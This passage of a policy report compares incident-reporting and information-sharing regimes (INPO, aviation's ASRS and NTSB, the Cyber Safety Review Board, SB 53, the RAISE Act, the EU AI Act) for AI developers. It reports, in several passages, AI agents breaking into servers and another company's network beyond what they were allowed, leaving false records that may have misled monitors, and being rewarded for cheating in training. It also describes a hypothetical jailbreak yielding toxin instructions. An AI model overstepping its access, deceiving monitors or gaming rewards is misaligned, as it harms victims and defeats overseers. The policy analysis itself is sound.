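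The official documents give this account little support. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempts the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups advising the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The charter doesn't mention immunity from lawsuits or from antitrust law. It says that the council's activities remain subject to all applicable laws, and that members who want sensitive information protected must mark it under whichever other law protects it. A CISA question-and-answer sheet (2024) describes the exemption the same way and warns that freedom-of-information law still applies to the council's records, though some of that law's exceptions may let the government withhold them.

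The former official also seems to describe the 2015 Act too narrowly, because the antitrust protection that Perkins Coie describes covers sharing among private companies.

ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption from the advisory committee law. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the clause from the founding notice, and AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports that meetings will be closed, although CISA must publish the agendas. Under these formal terms, companies seem to have lost much less than they say.

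They may also have lost some protection for frank discussion. The old charter barred participants from telling the public or the press what they had learned in meetings unless an official gave written permission. The sector councils also chose their own members, whereas under ANCHOR-CI, CISA approves members and can appoint more. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, points out that the founding notice leaves out many of the old charter's detailed rules, which will presumably reappear in bylaws. She now runs an organisation that wants councils to govern themselves, but her concern is reasonable. An executive may well be less frank when the government decides who attends and nobody has yet written down who may repeat what is said.

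If executives spoke freely because their lawyers thought, even mistakenly, that CIPAC protected them, they may stop now that people say the protection is gone. DHS could publish a plain explanation of which existing laws cover what companies say in these meetings. If those laws left a gap, Congress would have to fill it, because DHS can't exempt companies from antitrust law by issuing a notice.

### The government's automated feed

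The 2015 Act also led DHS to build Automated Indicator Sharing, which opened in 2016. Participants' computers send indicators to the government in a standard format, and the system distributes them to the other participants within minutes. Joining was free and came with all the Act's protections. If legal risk and inconvenience had been the main reasons companies held back, they would have been expected to use the system heavily.

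Few of the organisations that joined the US Department of Homeland Security's system for sharing cyber threat indicators contributed to it. Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators, while about 190 were receiving them. The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent.

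Part of the fall in volume happened because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. This shows how much the system relied on a few senders, and it means the fall isn't evidence that hundreds of companies lost interest at once. The inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that contribute data.

The volume figures are a poor measure of how useful the system was, because earlier audits had found that most indicators arrived without enough context for anyone to act on them. A bare network address is a typical example. A hospital that receives one doesn't know what the attacker did from it or whether a harmless website now uses it, so blocking it might cause more trouble than the attack. Losing a million such entries may matter less than losing one good description of how a break-in worked. Larkfield's competitors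 would have the same problem if they received the text of a jailbreak without knowing which model it worked on or how often.

### Why members hold back

Economists had predicted that companies would take more information than they gave. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that sharing can let companies reach the same level of security for less money. But each company does better still by *free riding*, which means receiving reports and sending none. Without some incentive to contribute, sharing may break down and the savings may disappear.

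A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Larkfield and one rival each know of a jailbreak that the other doesn't. A company gains 5 points from receiving a report, because it can fix its model before an attacker uses the jailbreak. It loses 3 points when it sends one, to account for staff time, legal advice and the risk that the rival will use the weakness against it in a sales pitch. In each cell, Larkfield's result comes first.

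| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **Larkfield withholds** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Larkfield does better by withholding, whatever its rival does. If the rival shares, Larkfield gets 5 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If the rival withholds, Larkfield gets nothing by withholding and loses 3 by sharing. The same is true for the rival, so both withhold and get nothing, though each would have gained 2 if both had shared.

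Legal protection reduces what a company loses by sharing but doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet. If the 2015 Act cut that loss from 3 to 1, two companies that shared would get 4 each, but either could still get 5 by keeping quiet while the other shared. This may help explain why so few organisations contributed to the automated feed even though the law protected them.

Repeated exchange helps more. Suppose sharing a report still takes the original 3 points from a company, but the companies expect to exchange reports every month and the group expels anyone who withholds. Larkfield would gain 3 points in the month it cheated, then lose 2 points every month afterwards, so it would be worse off after two months of losses. The threat of expulsion works only if the other members notice the cheating, which is easier in a group of six than in a feed with hundreds of participants. Even in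 a small group, it is hard to tell a member that is hiding a jailbreak from one that hasn't found any.

A company may also gain directly from warning a rival. If an attack on the rival would frighten Larkfield's own customers or bring new regulation on the industry, preventing it might be worth 4 points to Larkfield. Larkfield would then share information whether or not the rival did, because the 4 points it gains exceed the 3 it loses by sharing.

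In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose modelled information sharing between competing companies. When one company shared more, the other responded by sharing more and spending more on security. Sharing was more valuable in more competitive industries and to larger firms. These results depend on assumptions about how security, prices and demand affect one another, and a jailbreak may not affect demand in the same way as a stolen customer database. Still, they are a reason not to assume that rivalry between AI developers makes sharing hopeless.

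### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators solved much of the free-riding problem, though under unusual conditions. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident turned the public against every nuclear company, including those that had done nothing wrong. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every commercial reactor operator in the United States belongs to it.

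INPO inspects each plant about every two years instead of waiting for members to volunteer information. The inspection team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches people work, writes a confidential report and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the industry's chief executives see them at their annual meeting. Executives whose plants have done badly have to face colleagues who know that an accident at one of those plants could shut their own plants too.

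Embarrassment alone did not always get companies to act. INPO's private criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was accurate and went on for years, but the plant's owner acted on it only after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant. The commission ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's top executives soon left.

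The industry's own insurance company takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a member money even though the public never hears of it. The regulator's staff can also read INPO's inspection reports, which makes it harder for INPO to be lenient with its members.

INPO has kept its material private while sharing it with the government. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for INPO reports that the regulator held. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the regulator could keep them secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The same reasoning might protect an AI company that volunteers an incident report to an agency, but the company would have to make that argument after someone had requested the document.

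Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, and supporters give INPO much of the credit. The regulator was also tightening its own rules then, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while both INPO and the regulator were inspecting the plant.

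### Fingerprints of extremist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is closer to an AI consortium, because large technology companies founded it and exchange technical data about misuse. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set it up in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of *hashes*, which are strings of characters that a program calculates from an image or video to identify it, like a fingerprint. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. The others can then look for matches on their own services without exchanging the video, and each decides what to do with a match.

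The database works quickly, which matters when thousands of people are uploading the same footage. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people kept uploading edited versions of the video to avoid detection. Facebook said it added the hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions to the database. Other members could then check uploads against those hashes without having to discover each version themselves.

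Critics object that outsiders can't check what the database contains. A hash can't be turned back into the video, so even someone with the whole list couldn't tell whether an entry came from an execution, a news report or a film activists kept as evidence of a war crime. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), warned that such arrangements let a few companies jointly set the limits of speech with nobody in particular accountable for the result. GIFCT publishes totals and broad categories, and members can dispute an entry, but neither lets a person whose video was removed find out whether the database was the reason.

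The critics can't easily show how often mistakes happen, for the same reason. YouTube has removed footage of the Syrian war that human rights groups were collecting as evidence, but its own software could have done that without the shared database. GIFCT could settle much of the argument by letting independent researchers examine the original material behind a random sample of entries.

AI developers could run into the same problem. Suppose Larkfield shares a jailbreak disguised as a question about vaccine research, and five other companies train their filters on it. If the filters also start to block real questions about vaccines, several companies may refuse the same scientist. She would have no way of knowing that the refusals all came from one report, and the companies might not notice either, because each would see only its own complaints.

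### How an AI group compares

The closed groups with the best results gave members a reason to contribute, sent them information they could use, and let somebody outside put pressure on those who ignored it. INPO did all three. The automated feed was fast and offered legal protection, but it could do very little to make organisations contribute if they only received information, and much of what it sent was hard to use. GIFCT's members had an obvious use for the hashes, but outsiders have no good way to find its mistakes.

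The Frontier Model Forum benefits from being small. Its six members can get to know each other's security staff, and they would probably notice if one of them never shared anything. They also have the skill to use a detailed report, which many recipients of the automated feed lacked. But many AI developers remain outside the Forum, whereas INPO could inspect every commercial reactor in the country. An AI-ISAC, if the government ever creates one, would reach more companies but might attract more free riders.

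One AI developer's failure would harm the others only in some cases. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But most electricity companies in 1979 had their own territories and did not compete for customers, as AI developers do. After a lesser failure, some of a developer's customers would switch to its rivals within a week, so those rivals may gain more from the failure than they lose.

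The largest difference is outside pressure. No regulator or insurer is known to read what the Forum's members send each other, and the agreement is voluntary, so a member that ignored a warning would face at most the disapproval of five competitors. The Forum could change this without publishing any jailbreaks by letting an outside evaluator, bound to secrecy, see which members contribute and how quickly they fix what others report, much as the nuclear regulator reads INPO's reports. Members might then share less for fear of what the evaluator would find. That risk is greater for a voluntary group than for one that inspects its members anyway. Nuclear operators accepted inspection after an accident had threatened their whole industry.

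## How does aviation protect confidential reports and still publish its findings?

American aviation learns from its mistakes through two linked systems. NASA collects confidential reports of errors and near misses, removes the names and publishes the lessons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than NASA or the NTSB, writes the rules of flying and punishes people who break them.

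### Reports without names

The reporting system began after one airline's warning did not reach other airlines. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance and nearly hit a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

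The FAA started a reporting programme the following May, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976, NASA began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Suppose a pilot reports entering a runway without permission. Two analysts read the report within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever can fix it. They return the strip of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing and destroy the original report. Reports they analyse in detail go into a public database, again without names.

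The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it, according to the FAA. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the strip and avoid a fine or suspension, but only on these conditions:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
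- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

Even then, the FAA can formally find that the pilot broke the rules. It gives up only the penalty.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. It had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The area met official standards, but the airport accepted that pilots might struggle to see the markings in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement there for a taxiway. Accident investigators would have had no reason to examine the X until after an accident.

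These figures don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to file them.

### Findings without lawsuits

When an aircraft crashes, the NTSB sends investigators, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The Secretary of Transportation, who oversees the FAA, has to answer recommendations in writing but doesn't have to accept them. Because the NTSB doesn't regulate aviation, it can blame a crash on a bad FAA rule without criticising its own work.

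The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. Lawyers still argue about whether this covers the facts in a report. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* says courts will admit the factual portions at most, and never the Board's opinion about the cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in Washington state in which the court excluded a report even though one side argued that its facts were admissible.

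The ban covers only the report, so the victims' families can still sue over the crash, question witnesses under oath and hire their own experts. But AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* points out that pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over, while the NTSB gives aircraft and engine manufacturers access to its investigations and asks for their views on the final report. The manufacturers know the machines best, but they are also the companies the families may want to sue.

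### Why the combination works

Secrecy and publication conflict less in aviation because NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret and publishes the lesson. The airport in Los Angeles had to know which X was confusing, but it didn't need the pilot's name. After a crash, everyone knows which airline was involved, so the law instead protects candor by keeping the Board's analysis out of damages suits.

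The systems also cover different events. Accidents fall outside the waiver, so a pilot who reports a crash to NASA can still be penalized. The FAA gives up some penalties for lesser mistakes and in return learns about hazards it would otherwise have missed.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for computer security. DHS set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with members from government and industry (Cyber Safety Review Board, *2023 Year in Review*, 2024).

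The Board's first review covered Log4j, free code that many programs use to record their activity. The public learned in December 2021 of a flaw in it that let attackers run their own commands on other people's computers. The Board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Attackers seemed to have exploited the flaw less than many experts had feared, but the Board could not be sure, because reporting was largely voluntary and many organisations had not kept track.

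A later review dealt with a single company, Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into its cloud email service and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blamed a series of avoidable errors. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board's verdict that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board also urged Microsoft to publish its plans for reform, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber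 review board finds*.

The review also led Microsoft to correct its public account. In September 2023, the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the digital key they used. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate but didn't correct it until the following March, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside investigator, readers might have kept believing the first version.

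The Board had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on interviews and documents that companies gave voluntarily. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with less to lose from a public refusal might have declined.

*The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the record of a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, includes testimony from three witnesses on the Board's independence. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, said that an NTSB built the same way would have the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive investigating crashes. The Board's members had other full-time jobs, and she thought their first two reports had settled for simple points everyone could agree on. The Microsoft report, published less than three months later, was much tougher. But her point about conflicts of interest still holds, since a member's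 employer may compete with the company under review.

Wheeler wanted full-time investigators who could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. She opposed giving that power to the existing Board, because members from industry could have used it against competitors. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, replied in effect that a board must accept some conflicts of interest, because members with no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems they investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members and a way to replace anyone who had to stand aside.

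The government had not settled any of this when, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board was then investigating how hackers linked to China had got into nine American telecommunications companies. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had served on other DHS committees, called the dismissals purely political. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to bring the Board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

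The Board's members were easy to remove because a president had created it by order. The NTSB has a stronger legal basis because Congress created it by law, though Trump removed its vice chairman in 2025, before the vice chairman's term had ended.

Two bills in Congress would try again and extend the idea to AI. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the first, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in September. It would create a five-member board that could issue subpoenas but would not assign legal fault. The president would appoint members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The bill comes close to combining both aviation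 systems in one body.

The second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, dates from 18 November. Its board would also have no enforcement powers, but it would be part of CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. CISA is part of DHS and has been writing rules that require some companies to report cyber incidents, so the investigators would be less separate from the rule-makers than the NTSB is from the FAA.

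### What carries over to AI

Removing names protects people who report in aviation because many thousands of them file reports and most of their mistakes could have happened to anyone. It would protect AI developers much less, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which company a report came from, as they could with reports from members of the Frontier Model Forum.

A confidential reporting system for AI could hide the person more easily than the company. Larkfield's tester, who warned about the jailbreak a month before anyone fixed it, could tell an outside body about the delay, and readers might identify Larkfield without learning who had spoken. The FAA can reassure pilots because it controls the punishment they fear, but AI testers don't need a government licence and are more likely to fear their employer. A regulator's promise to waive fines wouldn't help them,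 so a confidential system for AI staff would also need legal protection against dismissal.

Commercial secrets are also a difficulty for AI, because the cause of an incident may lie in how a company trains its models, whereas the position of a painted X has no commercial value. An investigator could read the training details in confidence and publish only the lesson. This seems possible, since OpenAI's own report disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded cheating without revealing how to build the model.

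AI also has no agreed body to investigate incidents. As Johnson notes, developers set the terms on which outsiders such as METR get access. It isn't even clear whom a developer should tell about an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal, Australia's prime minister said the company had sent its findings to a general government inbox. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

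Preserved data could give AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot fly a crashed aircraft again. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of an incident and changed what they were told. Investigators can run this kind of test only if the developer has kept the model and the logs and lets them use both.

### The legal risk of a candid postmortem

Suppose someone used the toxin instructions from Larkfield's model and injured a bystander, who then sued. To prove negligence, the bystander would have to show that Larkfield had not taken reasonable care and that this had contributed to the injury. A candid postmortem would supply much of the evidence for the first point, because it would give the date of the tester's warning and explain that a manager had delayed the repair.

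Shareholders may also sue if a postmortem contradicts what a company told investors. This risk will matter more to Anthropic if it goes public, which it filed to do in October 2026.

Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later repair to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. But many courts don't extend this protection to a company's analysis of what went wrong.

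Companies therefore often have their lawyers commission the investigation, hoping the report will count as confidential legal work, but this doesn't always succeed. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often respond to this risk by limiting who sees the findings and discouraging investigators from writing them down. Fear of lawsuits can therefore stop a company's own engineers from learning what happened, even if nobody planned to publish the findings.

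### What a safe harbour could protect

A safe harbour could protect developers as well as the outsiders who report flaws to them. Kara recommends trying such arrangements to encourage early reporting. They could range from a narrow rule about evidence to full immunity:

| Type of protection | What it would prevent | What the injured bystander could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report barred as evidence, as with the NTSB | Quoting the report in a damages suit | Sue, obtain emails and logs, question the manager |
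| Penalty waived, as with the FAA | A fine for an unintended breach | Sue, and use any official finding that Larkfield broke the rules, if the court allows it |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Any claim for damages | Nothing in court |

A safe harbour could protect negligent developers, and immunity clearly would. Larkfield could ignore a warning, wait until someone got hurt and then escape the consequences by describing its failure honestly. Other developers would learn something from the report, but they would also learn that they could be careless without being penalised.

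The FAA's conditions would deal with much of this. Larkfield's violation was intentional, because its manager delayed the repair on purpose. Someone was hurt, which would probably count as an accident. The 10 days for reporting started with the tester's warning, when Larkfield should have known about the problem, and ran out long before anyone wrote a report. An engineer who accidentally switched off a filter and reported it the next day, before anyone had misused the model, would qualify.

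Poor judgement is harder to classify. OpenAI's on-call staff deliberately let a test continue after an alert, but OpenAI says that leaders did not understand what the agents' message board meant. A safe harbour that excluded every deliberate decision would leave out many of the cases other developers could learn most from. But covering every honest mistake would give companies a reason to say that nobody had understood the warning.

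Barring only the report would harm victims less, but they would still have to reconstruct what the investigators had already found, and in AI the developer holds nearly all the evidence. This version is fairer if the developer must also preserve its logs and give them to a court.

At the Senate hearing, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, asked for broader protection. He wanted everything the Cyber Safety Review Board acquired to be exempt from use in lawsuits and enforcement. Taken literally, this could let a company stop plaintiffs from using a damaging email by giving it to the Board. Congress could avoid that by protecting only statements made for the investigation and leaving existing documents available to courts.

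Nobody knows how much more developers would report under a safe harbour. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but it now also receives reports through other aviation safety programmes, so the waiver can't explain the whole increase. Companies rarely contributed to the government's automated feed of cyber threats even though the law protected them. Kara's suggestion of a pilot scheme therefore makes sense, particularly if someone compares how early and how detailed the reports are with and without the protection.

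### Singapore's proposal

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He cited aviation's practice of studying incidents and near misses and sharing the lessons, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

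Countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* quotes Wong as saying participation could remain voluntary. He wanted to test what works before anyone built a larger system.

Wong also pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models see serious failures too. Reports from users would be easier to keep anonymous, because there are far more users than developers. A hospital could describe how a model nearly caused a mistake without being identified, though readers might still recognise the model.

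The proposal, as reported, would adopt aviation's practice of sharing lessons but doesn't specify who would investigate or what protection people who report incidents would get. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, says in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that under international aviation rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame or liability. When an aircraft crashes abroad, those rules also entitle the country where it was made to take part in the investigation, which brings in the people who know the design.

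A pilot scheme for AI would need something similar, because the hospital would have only its own record of the failure, while the developer would have the model and most of the logs. Many of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Neither country's leader signed the September declaration on controlling frontier AI that led to the October meeting, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Without the two countries, the scheme could still collect users' reports and spot patterns, but it would depend on the developers' goodwill to find out why a model had failed.

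## What must be published or reported under law and government guidance?

Singapore's pilot would be voluntary, like most of the arrangements described so far, but the law already requires AI developers to disclose some information. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. US agencies have also issued non-binding guidance on AI incidents. Several companies made further voluntary promises in Paris in November.

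### California, New York and the European Union

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must describe the company's internal governance, its incident response plans, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report, which resembles a short system card. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this report includes the model's intended uses, a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of outside evaluators.

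Developers send other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, and every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" there. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

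New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. The final version is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. But New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and this office can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers must tell the department who owns them and share the cost of administering these disclosures.

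The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet this and other duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

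| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Binding and in force | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Act binding and in force, code voluntary |
| **What must be public** | Large developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports on new models | Same as California | Act: summary of training data. Code: summaries of the framework and risk reports, where these help to manage the risk |
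| **What goes only to an authority** | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Similar to California, plus a statement of ownership | Incident reports, full framework and risk reports |
| **What a company may cut from published documents** | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar to California | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
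| **Which incidents count** | Death or injury from tampering with model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some kinds of deception by a model | Similar to California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law. Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
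| **Whether lessons reach other developers** | Only through a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 | Possibly, through the new office's annual reports | No routine sharing required |

A company that cuts material from a document it publishes under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators can ask for it later. Anthropic makes a similar promise to explain cuts in its policy on Risk Reports.

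Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The European Commission, which gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, can impose up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

### What the deadlines and reports leave out

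New York's deadline will often be much stricter than California's, but it may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul said the 72 hours would run from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. On that reading, a company can gain time by investigating slowly. Suppose Larkfield finds signs of trouble on 1 March and takes three weeks to decide that they amount to a critical safety incident. Its report to New York would be due on 25 March. California's 15 days run from discovery, so its report there could be due on 16 March, although Larkfield might argue that it didn't discover an incident until it recognised one.

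The reports can be very short. According to IRMI, New York will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California asks for the same four things. Larkfield could provide all four without explaining why its filter failed, so even an agency that wanted to warn other developers might have little to tell them.

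Companies that sign the European code promise to report much more. They describe the chain of events and the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. European officials should therefore learn more than American ones. However, GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, so a competitor with the same weakness may never hear about it.

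### When Larkfield would have to report

If Larkfield's jailbreak produced instructions for a toxin but nobody used them, Larkfield would probably not have to report it under any of these laws. The case is more surprising if somebody uses the instructions and seriously injures one bystander.

In California, that injury would probably not make the event reportable. The customer did not steal or alter the model's weights, and Larkfield had not lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, since it did what a person asked. The remaining possibility is harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Injury to one person is far below that threshold. In the EU, serious harm to one person's health is enough if the AI system led to it, directly or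 indirectly. Larkfield might therefore have to report the same kind of injury in the EU but not in California.

California's legislators were trying to prevent catastrophes, so they had a reason to leave ordinary injuries to the courts. But a jailbreak that has helped injure one person could help injure many more. If an office learns about it only after dozens of people have been hurt, it can investigate but can no longer prevent those injuries.

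### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face in July did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Their position is understandable under the state's definition, because nobody died or was physically injured, and nobody has claimed anything close to $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's network, but the definition does not include such a break-in by itself.

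The closest fit is the part of the definition that requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

This is harder to rule out. The published reports leave open whether the agents' false records misled OpenAI's monitors. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. Someone would also have to judge whether the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and people could reasonably disagree.

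GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The European rules suit this kind of event better because they do not require anyone to have been hurt. Serious harm to property can qualify, and companies that sign the code promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model. OpenAI may not have been legally required to notify the authorities, since companies can also do so voluntarily. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act mainly concerns models already on the market.

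### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its September policy brief, GovAI argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
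3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

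The July attack is good evidence for the fourth recommendation, because Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. A victim that could identify the developer within hours could ask it to stop the agents during the attack.

The third and fifth depend on each other, because an investigator can do little if the developer has already deleted its logs. The seventh would change the most for other developers, because neither the state laws nor the EU rules currently guarantee that they will learn why a safeguard failed.

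The first two would change which events a developer has to report, and OpenAI's timeline shows roughly how much this could matter. On 5 July, its staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. Under a 72-hour deadline starting that day, an agency would have received a report by 8 July, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the faster report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to keep its hacking tests switched off, because OpenAI's own staff had the same information and restarted the tests.

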